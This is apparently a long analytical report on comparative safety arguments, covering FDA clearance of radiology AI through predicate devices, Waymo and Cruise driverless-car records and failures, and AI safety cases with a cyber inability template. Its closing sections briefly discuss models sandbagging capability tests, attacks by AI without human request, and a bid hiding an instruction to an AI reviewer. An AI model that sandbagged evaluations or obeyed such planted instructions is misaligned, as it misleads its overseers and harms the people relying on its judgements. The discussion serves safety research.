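In 2018 the FDA authorised OsteoDetect, a program that detects bone fractures, through the De Novo route. The manufacturer of Transpara, which detects breast lesions on mammograms, then named OsteoDetect as its predicate, and the FDA cleared it. Both programs mark a suspicious area on an image and help a clinician diagnose it, so their purposes match at that level of description, and the FDA has a single category for such software. The comparison could help the FDA decide what kind of test to ask for, but it could not show whether Transpara finds cancers, because detecting fractures is a different task.

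Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a preprint, traced the predicates of 98 radiology programs that the FDA had cleared by October 2023. The 67 triage programs all descended from one earlier triage program, and the researchers saw no mismatch in function. Among the 25 programs that help with diagnosis, they found several:

| New program | What it detects | Predicate | What the predicate detects |
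|---|---|---|---|
| Transpara | Breast lesions | OsteoDetect | Bone fractures |
| Critical Care | Collapsed lung | BoneView | Bone fractures |
| EchoGo Pro | Coronary artery disease | Koios DS for Breast | Breast lesions |
| Brainomix 360 e-ASPECTS | Bleeding in the brain | QuantX | Breast lesions |

After the FDA cleared Transpara, eight other makers of breast-imaging software cited it as their predicate, which at least had the same task as their own products.

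The public summaries contain little about the evidence behind these clearances. None of the 98 described how experts had labelled the training images, and 56 did not describe how the manufacturer had established the correct answers used to score the program. Seven manufacturers had used biopsies, which are the most convincing standard for cancer. The FDA does not have to publish everything it receives, so its reviewers may have seen much more. But a hospital that wants to check a program has only the summary and whatever else the manufacturer publishes. Youssef and colleagues found peer-reviewed publications for 13 of the programs, and only two of the publications were prospective randomised trials.

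### Predicates without AI

In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter and colleagues (2023) found that more than a third of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 descended from products that contained no AI. They also found that the task often changed from one device to the next, especially in radiology.

The share had hardly changed by 2024. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, identified 141 different products that manufacturers had cited as their main predicate that year, and 50 of them (35%) had no AI. The true share without AI may be somewhat lower, because the researchers counted a predicate as AI only if it was on the FDA's list, which is incomplete. But they looked only at the immediate predicate, and some of the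 91 AI predicates presumably had predecessors without AI.

Suppose the predicate lets a radiologist measure a tumour by hand on the screen, and the new program finds and measures the tumour by itself. Both produce a length in millimetres, and the manufacturer can show that the lengths agree, but the new program can also fail in a way the predicate cannot, by overlooking the tumour.

### Failure modes that the older devices lack

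A program may lose accuracy when it meets patients or scanners unlike those it learned from. Almarie and colleagues cite a review of eleven studies of AI in heart disease, nine of which found significant differences in performance between racial and ethnic groups. Sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom a program correctly identifies, differed between Black and White patients by as much as 13 percentage points (52.6% against 39.6%), or 13 more missed patients in every hundred who were sick. These were research studies, and the FDA had not necessarily cleared the programs.

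Products from different companies may also disagree about the same patient. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of software that measures plaque in the arteries of the heart, reports weaker evidence that products agree with each other than that they work reliably across different scan settings. A finding of substantial equivalence does not establish that two current products would give the same answer.

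Accuracy can also change after the sale without anyone noticing. A program can perform worse when a hospital replaces its scanners or starts to treat older patients, even though nobody has altered the program. Suppose a program that flags bleeding in the brain used to catch 90 of every 100 cases and now catches 80. The ten additional patients it misses wait in the ordinary queue with patients whose scans were normal. The hospital would discover the decline only if somebody compared the program's output with the final diagnoses.

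Clinicians may be able to catch such errors, but they may also defer to the program, which psychologists call automation bias. In April 2026, the FDA answered a petition that claimed radiologists would readily notice if AI software got worse. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the agency disagreed, because often nobody knows the true diagnosis when the radiologist reads the scan. When a program marks a lump on a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor needs a biopsy to be sure whether it is cancer. A manufacturer that tests only the software will not learn how radiologists behave when it is wrong, so the principles that the American, Canadian and British regulators published in 2021 emphasise the performance of clinician and software together.

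Programs that write text can fail in more ways than programs that mark a spot on a scan. They can describe a fracture that does not exist or put a tumour on the wrong side, in the same fluent prose as a correct report. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA acknowledged in 2026 that these errors can look entirely credible and that testing every possible input is impractical.

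### Clinical evidence and recalls

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the evidence for 691 devices that the FDA had authorised by 2023. Only 368 had a summary that described a study, and six of those studies were randomised trials. Where manufacturers stated how they had collected their data, five out of six had used existing records. Only 31 summaries gave demographic details. Reporting has since improved, but Almarie and colleagues found data on race or ethnicity for just 26 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024.

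For the 323 devices with a reported sample size, the median was 300. Suppose 100 of a study's 300 patients have the disease and the program finds 90 of them. Its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 83% to 94%, which is precise enough for many purposes. But if ten of the 100 belong to an ethnic minority and the program finds eight of those, the plausible range for that group is about 49% to 94%. A study of this size can therefore support a claim about patients in general and still miss a serious loss of accuracy in one group.

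Hardly any manufacturers measured whether patients did better. Laurent cites an analysis of 1,357 AI devices, only three of which had evidence on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. An accurate program may make no difference to patients if it finds only what the radiologist would have found anyway.

Recalls have been fairly uncommon. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports that 5.8% of the 691 devices, or about 40, have been recalled, mostly because of software problems. Muehlematter and colleagues thought that only a few of the recalls they examined might have involved the AI itself. This is some evidence that the devices are reasonably safe, but the same recall rate would be stronger evidence for hip implants, because a failed hip leads to another operation, which a national registry records. When a program misses a tumour, the doctors may blame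 the radiologist or think that the tumour was too small to see. Without a clinical study that establishes every patient's true diagnosis, such errors can continue for years and never lead to a recall.

### Pre-agreed change plans and monitoring

Manufacturers often want to retrain their software after clearance. Previously, a significant change could require another submission to the FDA. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer's original application describes the changes it plans to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects it expects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The agency published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025.

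Suppose a company wants its software to work with a new type of scanner. In the plan, the company promises to test the retrained program on 1,000 scans not used in training, and to release it only if it finds at least as many cancers as the version the FDA cleared. Because the company compares every update with that original version, small losses cannot build up as they can along a chain of predicates. But the plan covers only the company's changes to its software, so it offers no protection when a hospital's patients or equipment change.

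Few manufacturers have used the option so far. Almarie and colleagues found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, before the final advice appeared.

Monitoring after sale could detect changes at the hospital, but the FDA has mostly published recommendations on it. The 2021 principles call for developers to be able to monitor their models in use but are not mandatory. Detailed advice from January 2025 on managing AI devices throughout their working lives was still a draft in September 2026. The agency has also asked the industry for ideas on monitoring (Medical Device Network, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*).

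### Harrison.ai's petition

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, petitioned the FDA to let some manufacturers skip the 510(k) review. Under the proposal, a company that already had clearance for one product in a category could sell further products in that category without a new review. In return, it would monitor them after sale, publish information about them and train their users. The petition covered four categories of software for triage, detection and diagnosis.

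The company mainly argued that patients lose out when useful software arrives late. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, it cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists in the United States by 2033 and says AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there, far less than in Europe or Asia-Pacific. It blames regulation for the difference.

The petition was itself an argument from precedent, in which the FDA would infer from the company's earlier success that its next product was also sound. Most of the more than 45 comments opposed it. The Radiological Society of North America pointed out that the exemption would cover entirely new products, including ones with a novel design or new sources of data. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, said that the existing review successfully filters out algorithms that could harm patients, according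 to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. The American College of Radiology listed conditions for any exemption, such as narrower eligibility and more information for the FDA about exempted products.

The FDA refused on 1 April 2026, replying that clearance of one product does not show that a manufacturer is competent to develop another, because each task needs its own data, clinical expertise and standard of correctness. Carey reports that the agency also reviewed every device it had cleared in one category over several years and found that it had put all the applications on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those manufacturers already had a clearance for similar software. Some of the problems may have been minor faults of method, but the record is hard to reconcile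 with the claim that experienced companies no longer need review.

The FDA accepted a fracture program as the predicate for Transpara, a breast program, yet when it refused Harrison.ai's petition it said that even detection software and diagnosis software are not interchangeable. The two decisions differ because a company using the 510(k) route still has to submit test results for the new task. The petition would have removed the FDA's chance to examine those results before sale, leaving only the comparison.

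Harrison.ai is right that delay has a downside, but the 510(k) review may not cause much of it. Almarie and colleagues found a median review time of 151 days for devices cleared in 2024, and according to Carey the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025. Youssef and colleagues attribute slow adoption partly to doubts about whether the products are safe and effective. If they are right, weaker review could make hospitals more reluctant to buy.

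In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the government had already proposed exempting a range of devices, including AI software, from FDA review. The Biden administration withdrew the proposal that April, saying it had been "published without adequate scientific support", according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*.

### Generative AI devices

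Mesko reports that by September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. Two products that draft reports on chest X-rays, from Cognita and Aidoc, received a "breakthrough" designation earlier that year. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the designation speeds up development and review but does not permit a company to sell the product.

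Aidoc (2026) announced that its drafting tool was built on the same architecture as its cleared triage program and extended the same "clinically validated foundation". The triage program sorts abdominal CT scans, whereas the new tool drafts reports on chest X-rays. The shared architecture gives little information about how often those reports will be wrong, though it may be a good reason to expect competent engineering. Aidoc lists errors, inconsistencies and automation bias as known risks of such tools.

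In the European Union, an independent assessment body has already certified a product that helps draft reports. In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced that its software could detect 182 findings on CT scans, and that it had tested each one separately against criteria set in advance. It could do this because the software outputs a fixed list of findings, which a hospital's reporting system turns into a draft. A tester cannot test free text this way, because there is no complete list of what the program might write.

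On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that it says is not guidance and does not change policy. The paper suggests judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. For testing, it proposes borrowing from the way medical schools and licensing bodies assess doctors, who are not tested on every case they might meet. The manufacturer would first test the device broadly on clinical knowledge, communication and safe behaviour, then confirm the results under real or realistic clinical conditions, in some cases with a randomised trial.

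This would model the assessment on a human clinician rather than the older device. An exam is useful for assessing doctors because medical schools have long experience of how people who pass it go on to practise. There is no comparable experience with generative software, and a program that answers difficult questions correctly may still make mistakes that no qualified doctor would make. Much therefore depends on how demanding the second stage is.

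The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This could bring useful products to patients sooner, and some rare errors will appear only in wide use. But less than five months earlier, the FDA rejected Harrison.ai's petition partly because of the limitations of such monitoring, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Relying more on monitoring would make sense only if it had improved enough since then to catch the errors that reviewers let through.

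The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two measures of risk but warns that a badly calibrated system could delay treatment and discourage investment. In Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026), lawyers argue that the proposals would almost certainly require Congress to change the law. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, and the head of the agency's digital health centre has said formal guidance will follow.

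## Driverless cars measured against human drivers

Companies and regulators already compare driverless cars with human drivers, which resembles the FDA's idea of testing generative software the way medical schools test doctors. Human drivers are the obvious reference because driverless taxis replace them, and because police and insurers have recorded human crashes for decades. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that across 270 million miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been.

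This is much better evidence than the makers of hip implants or vaginal mesh had when they began selling them. But since 2023 driverless cars have dragged a woman along a street, driven past stopped school buses and blocked junctions during a power cut, and their low crash rate had not predicted any of these failures.

### Average drivers and careful drivers

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a minister must decide whether a vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally before approving it for use, guided by a statement of safety principles. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without them. The government consulted on a draft in 2026, and its *Statement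 of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the remaining legislation.

A careful and competent driver is a stricter standard than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose 10% of drivers cause 40% of crashes and everyone drives the same distance. The other 90% then crash at two-thirds of the average rate, so a driverless car that is 20% safer than average would still crash more often than they do. Police records give the average rate, but nobody keeps separate records for careful and competent drivers.

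A company can model such a driver instead. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that a fully attentive human driver would, according to its model, have hit her at about 14 mph. This is good evidence about braking, but the model puts the human in the same situation, presumably at the same speed. A careful driver who saw children and a crossing guard might already have slowed down. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, is investigating how the car is meant to behave near schools.

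The United States has no general requirement that vehicles be approved before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigates defects afterwards. States can require permits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles decides where driverless cars may operate, and in November 2025 it extended Waymo's area to the whole Bay Area and most of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, told CBS that driverless cars should meet a higher standard than human drivers.

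### How many miles a company needs

Deaths are so rare per mile that a short record without one is weak evidence of safety. If the true death rate is *p* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. A company that has driven *n* miles without a death can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is below 3/*n*.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to safety* (2016) applied this reasoning to American roads, where about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a company's cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. Injuries were about seventy times as common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same comparison would need only about 4 million miles without an injury.

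A single death raises the distance needed from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Waymo's record includes deaths if one counts crashes regardless of fault. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in one of the other vehicles.

It takes much longer to show that driverless cars are better than human drivers. RAND, the research organisation where Kalra and Paddock worked, estimated that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% lower death rate, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). That paper criticises RAND's statistical method as inaccurate for small numbers of crashes and proposes another for records with up to ten fatal crashes. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, its total would reach 5 billion in a little under 24 years.

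All these calculations assume a constant risk per mile. Waymo changes its software frequently, so some of its record comes from earlier versions of the product, as was true of the Nimrod's thirty years of flying.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's researchers have compared its cars with human drivers in two peer-reviewed studies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the first, from 2024. The second, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, on similar roads and in similar vehicles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results of another study, which used insurance claims. The last row below contains Waymo's own newer figures, which have not been peer reviewed.

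| Comparison | Miles | What it counted | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crash study | 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% |
| | | All police-reported crashes | 55% |
| Insurance study | 25.3 million | Claims for damage to property | 88% |
| | | Claims for bodily injury | 92% |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% |
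| Waymo, to June 2026 | 270 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% |
| | | Crashes with serious injury or worse | 95% |

Kusano and colleagues sorted crashes into eleven types. Crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle also fell by more than chance would explain. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the eleven types, although the study could have missed a real difference for the rarest types.

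The 82% figure for injury crashes is fairly precise. Waymo says it corresponds to 841 fewer crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,025. Given chance variation in the 185, the plausible range for the reduction is only about 79% to 85%. The figure for serious injuries is less precise because it is based on far fewer crashes. If Waymo had three where human drivers would have had sixty, for instance, the plausible range would be about 85% to 99%.

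Errors in the human benchmark could be larger than this. People often do not report minor crashes to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are, so researchers have to estimate the number of unreported crashes. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, so the insurance study made a second comparison with recent cars that have modern driver assistance. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%.

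The record covers limited conditions. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's human benchmark covers surface streets but not freeways, where the company began offering driverless rides to the public in November 2025. The figures also don't cover other companies' cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* includes every company that reports ADS crashes to NHTSA, but it compares only the mix of crash types, so it cannot show whether those companies' cars crash less often than people do.

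### The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over, which is often sensible after a minor crash. The woman was under the car, which dragged her about twenty feet.

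The crash statistics record this as one injury crash, started by a human driver. The figures are the same whether the car stays where it is or drives on with someone underneath. Most human drivers would realise they had hit a person and get out to look. That ability helps keep people safe, but crash rates do not measure it, so an engineer who works only from crash rates has no reason to ask whether the software has it.

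Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would stay put after a similar collision. Regulators withdrew Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations, according to the Reuters report *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). The DMV accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging, which Cruise denied. In 2024 the company admitted that it had sent NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging. Crash counts for driverless cars come from reports that the companies file themselves, which weakens the whole comparison with human drivers.

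### Waymo cars and school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped for a bus and then drove past while children could still be crossing. Waymo explained the cause in its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature to keep the car from obstructing buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, and some cars then moved off as if they were blocking the bus.

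By then Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million driverless miles, but hardly any of those miles could have revealed this fault, because the software change that caused it was new. The evidence came from Waymo's own monitoring, cameras on the buses and police citations. The fault did not show up in Waymo's crash rate because no car hit anyone.

The company and the authorities then acted in this order:

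1. On 17 October NHTSA opened an investigation. It noted that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA inferred that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.
2. Between 5 and 17 November Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles.
3. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating at the start and end of the school day. On 24 November Topka, who heads defect investigations at NHTSA, asked the company whether it had done so.
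4. On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a formal recall.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another violation, in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. This time a person made the mistake, while providing remote assistance, which an ordinary car does not have.

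Five ordinary passenger cars also passed the same bus while it was stopped. Waymo says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week, so they may well break this law less often than human drivers do. NHTSA still treated the behaviour as a defect. One reason to agree is that a company can correct its whole fleet with a single update, which is impossible with human drivers. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had occurred after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

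### Failures shared by a whole fleet

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that the answers came late, and cars stood in intersections with their hazard lights on.

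A procedure that works for one car can fail for hundreds because their questions form a queue. Suppose twenty assistants each take half a minute to answer a question, so together they answer forty a minute. They can easily keep up if 300 cars each send one question at different times over an hour, but if all 300 send one in the same minute, the last car waits seven and a half minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. Waymo said it had designed the confirmation process during its early deployment, when it had far fewer cars.

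At 5:46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from reaching a fire. The company paused its service at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), and resumed it the next day. The DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission said they were looking into the outage, and the DMV was already working on rules for remote drivers.

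The comparison with human drivers left out the fact that every car relies on the same software and the same remote assistants. Human drivers also make mistakes in a power cut, but they do not all wait for an answer from one office. A crash rate adds up what individual cars do, mile by mile, so it does not show how many might fail at once. It also leaves out the harm to people when waiting cars delay a fire engine.

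Shared software has since caused problems on freeways. On 18 May 2026 seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo stopped freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and resumed in late June with corrected software. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic, Boston 25 News' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports. California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction zones.

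Waymo had foreseen that freeways would be different. When it opened its freeway service to the public, Mawakana called a school-bus incident an "edge case" and said that on freeways "the edge cases are different" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). No one could tell from a good record on city streets how the cars would handle those cases. Even on city streets, several cars got stuck in floodwater during a San Francisco storm in November 2026, and Waymo paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

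### Comparison and hazard analysis in one safety case

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a company to write a safety case and have an independent assessor examine it. The standard contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the company has to address each one or justify leaving it out. It sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles. A good crash record can support the case, but the company still has to explain what the car does after a collision and what happens when remote assistants cannot keep up.

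Under the standard, companies should also attach measurements to the claims in the safety case and use them to keep checking the claims once the product is in use. If a company claims that its cars stay stopped for school buses, for example, it should count the times they fail to. One violation is evidence against the claim even if no child is hurt, so the company does not have to wait for the crash rate to rise.

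Waymo has published a description of its method, though not its full safety case. The safety case's top claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company looks for hazards in the equipment (such as a failed sensor), in how the car drives, and in how the service operates, including remote assistance. It also compares the cars' performance with human crash rates and with its model of an attentive driver.

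In the school-bus recall, Waymo used the comparison with human drivers to judge how serious the fault was, not to excuse it. On 30 October 2025 a Waymo committee decided to correct the software ahead of the normal schedule, and at the same meeting ordered an analysis of how much risk the fault added. The Safety Board later looked at how often human drivers commit the same offence, and still recalled the software. This method did not stop the fault from reaching the public, and the continued violations suggest that Waymo had not found every cause.

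### Whether a better average is enough

Critics object that a lower average can hide new kinds of harm, which may fall on people who never chose to ride in a driverless car. A CNN investigation found that Waymo's cars disrupt emergency services and have had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, according to Maxwell's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026). Total harm can also grow while the rate falls. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road, although its crash rate per mile is falling.

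Supporters reply that delay also leads to deaths. More than 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, about 108 a day. By Waymo's figures, its cars have roughly three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. At the company's pace in the second quarter of 2026, taking its cars off the road for three months would lead to about 150 additional injury crashes if human drivers covered the same miles on the same streets. That estimate depends on Waymo's benchmark, but even if the true benefit were half as large, a general ban would lead to a considerable number of additional injury crashes.

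The reply is convincing against a general ban but much weaker against narrow restrictions. Austin's schools asked Waymo to stay away only at the start and end of the school day, and the DMV's freeway ban still allowed the cars on surface streets, where the evidence for them is strongest. Such restrictions lose little of the benefit. Under them, as under the European railway rules, a good comparison counts only for the hazards it covers.

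Regulators imposed the freeway ban only after the failures happened, and they were lucky that nobody was hurt. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who helped write UL 4600, wants them to act earlier. After the power cut, he told Reuters that regulators should require some proof that the cars will also cope with an earthquake, which could knock out the traffic lights, block the streets and cut off the remote assistants at the same time.

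## How AI safety cases argue, and the cyber inability template

A company can measure a driverless taxi against human drivers because they do the same job. A general-purpose AI model can write essays, plan a holiday or look for flaws in a computer network, and no single kind of worker does all of that. When researchers began to draft safety cases for such models in 2024, they mostly used inability arguments, which claim that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. A model that is too weak to cause a harm cannot cause it in an unexpected way either, so an inability argument seems to solve the problem of unknown failure modes. But a developer can test only for the abilities it has thought of, and by September 2026 the best models had become too good at cyberattacks for the argument to apply to them.

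### Four families of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for the safety of AI systems into four families and illustrates them with the example of a robber who might steal a diamond.

| Family | What the developer claims | Why the diamond is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions | The robber is an infant |
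| Control | The system could not cause one under the restrictions that the developer has imposed | The robber is in jail |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause one but reliably behaves as intended | The robber does not steal |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the system safe | The head of the security company vouches for the diamond |

They expect developers to move to arguments further down the table as AI systems become more powerful. Inability is the simplest argument, because it does not depend on the developer's precautions or on how the system tends to behave.

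Trustworthiness is harder to show, since a system may behave well in every test and fail on some rare input. If one request in a million leads to catastrophic behaviour, a developer that tries 100,000 requests has about a 90% chance of seeing no problem. A product that answers ten million requests a day would nevertheless fail about ten times a day. Deference does not avoid this difficulty, because somebody must first show that the AI adviser is trustworthy.

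### Arguments by comparison

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds comparative arguments to the list. The researchers, most of them at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed 112 studies and classified the claims, arguments and evidence in them. In a comparative argument, the developer may show that a system makes no more errors than a human baseline, or argue that system X is safe because it is similar to system Y, which is safe.

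Their example of the second version is a new diagnostic tool with the same architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface has changed, so the developer infers that the new tool is safe. This simple argument from precedent has the usual weakness. If the new interface shows the tool's answer before the doctor has looked at the scan, doctors may defer to it more often, and two years of experience with the old interface would not reveal that. Lee and colleagues caution that the developer has to justify the similarity, and that such analogies weaken as systems diverge.

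They also found that developers who compare a system with a baseline often do not say whether anyone ever showed that the baseline was safe. The makers of the ASR hip had the same problem with the discontinued hips at the start of its chain of comparisons.

The researchers tried out a comparative argument on a pilot system for government tenders. Two people normally score each bid independently, but in the pilot OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the researchers measured how consistent the two reviewers were. On 200 synthetic tenders, inconsistency averaged 2.8% with the AI reviewer and 3.0% with two people. The researchers concluded that the new process was no worse than the old one.

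If these percentages are shares of the tenders, the difference is less than half a tender in 200, so it is no sign of improvement. More importantly, two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, for instance if both overrate well-written bids. A bidder could also hide an instruction to the model in a bid, which would have no effect on a human reviewer. A trial on synthetic tenders would reveal this only if someone had thought to include such a bid.

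### How the cyber template works

The most detailed inability argument is a template for cyber security by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at AISI. Its top claim is that a model, once released, poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They put no number on "unacceptable", because they thought nobody could yet calculate such a risk reliably. The developer supports the claim in five steps:

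1. It divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble known attacks, and novel ones.
2. For conventional attacks, it lists risk models. Each one combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the AI model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure.
3. It chooses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that stand in for the real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to find a string of text hidden in a practice system.
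4. It sets a threshold. With the model's help, the non-expert must not perform as well as someone in the next tier, a cybersecurity apprentice.
5. It runs the tests, and shows both that the results stayed below the threshold and that the testers got the best performance they could out of the model.

Suppose non-experts solve 3 of 40 challenges and apprentices solve 12, both using only internet search. Non-experts who also have the AI model solve 6. The model has doubled their score, but they still solve only half as many as the apprentices, so the result supports the claim.

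### Where an unlisted failure mode gets through

The developer does not test for novel attacks, because nobody can write a test for an attack nobody has imagined. Instead, it promises to watch for them, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues point out that the harm may occur before the developer can respond, and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer also cannot withdraw a model it has released for anyone to download. Goemans and colleagues note that earlier language models had not led to novel attacks. That was true, but it is weak evidence about more capable models.

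The list of risk models is another gap. The developer need only test the easiest ones, on the assumption that an AI model that cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with difficult ones. But AI models' abilities are more uneven than those of people, who usually learn the easy skills first. An AI model could fail an exercise that a beginner would pass and still be useful for a harder attack. Governments also keep some methods of attack secret, so a company may not know to list them.

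The risk models leave out two kinds of danger. Every risk model starts with a human attacker, so none covers an attack that an AI system carries out without anyone's request. The template also measures whether people gain skill, not whether they can attack more often, so an AI model that gave criminals no new skills but let each of them attack a hundred times as many targets would pass. Goemans and colleagues recognised both omissions and left them for later research.

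Proxy tasks can miss a dangerous ability too. A practice system contains a flaw planted for the player to find, whereas a real attacker has to decide where to look. Scores on separate exercises may not show what a model can do when it combines several skills. Developers may also be tempted to pick exercises their model does badly on. The template includes checks on the tasks and the threshold, but the claim that these checks cover everything relevant is an assumption without evidence.

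Finally, testers may underestimate the model because they don't try hard enough or because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. To guard against this, testers should try many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the task). But a hostile government might have a private database of software flaws to train it on. If better tools or data raised the score in the example from 6 to 13, the model would fail the test it had just passed. The template again assumes, without evidence, that low effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score.

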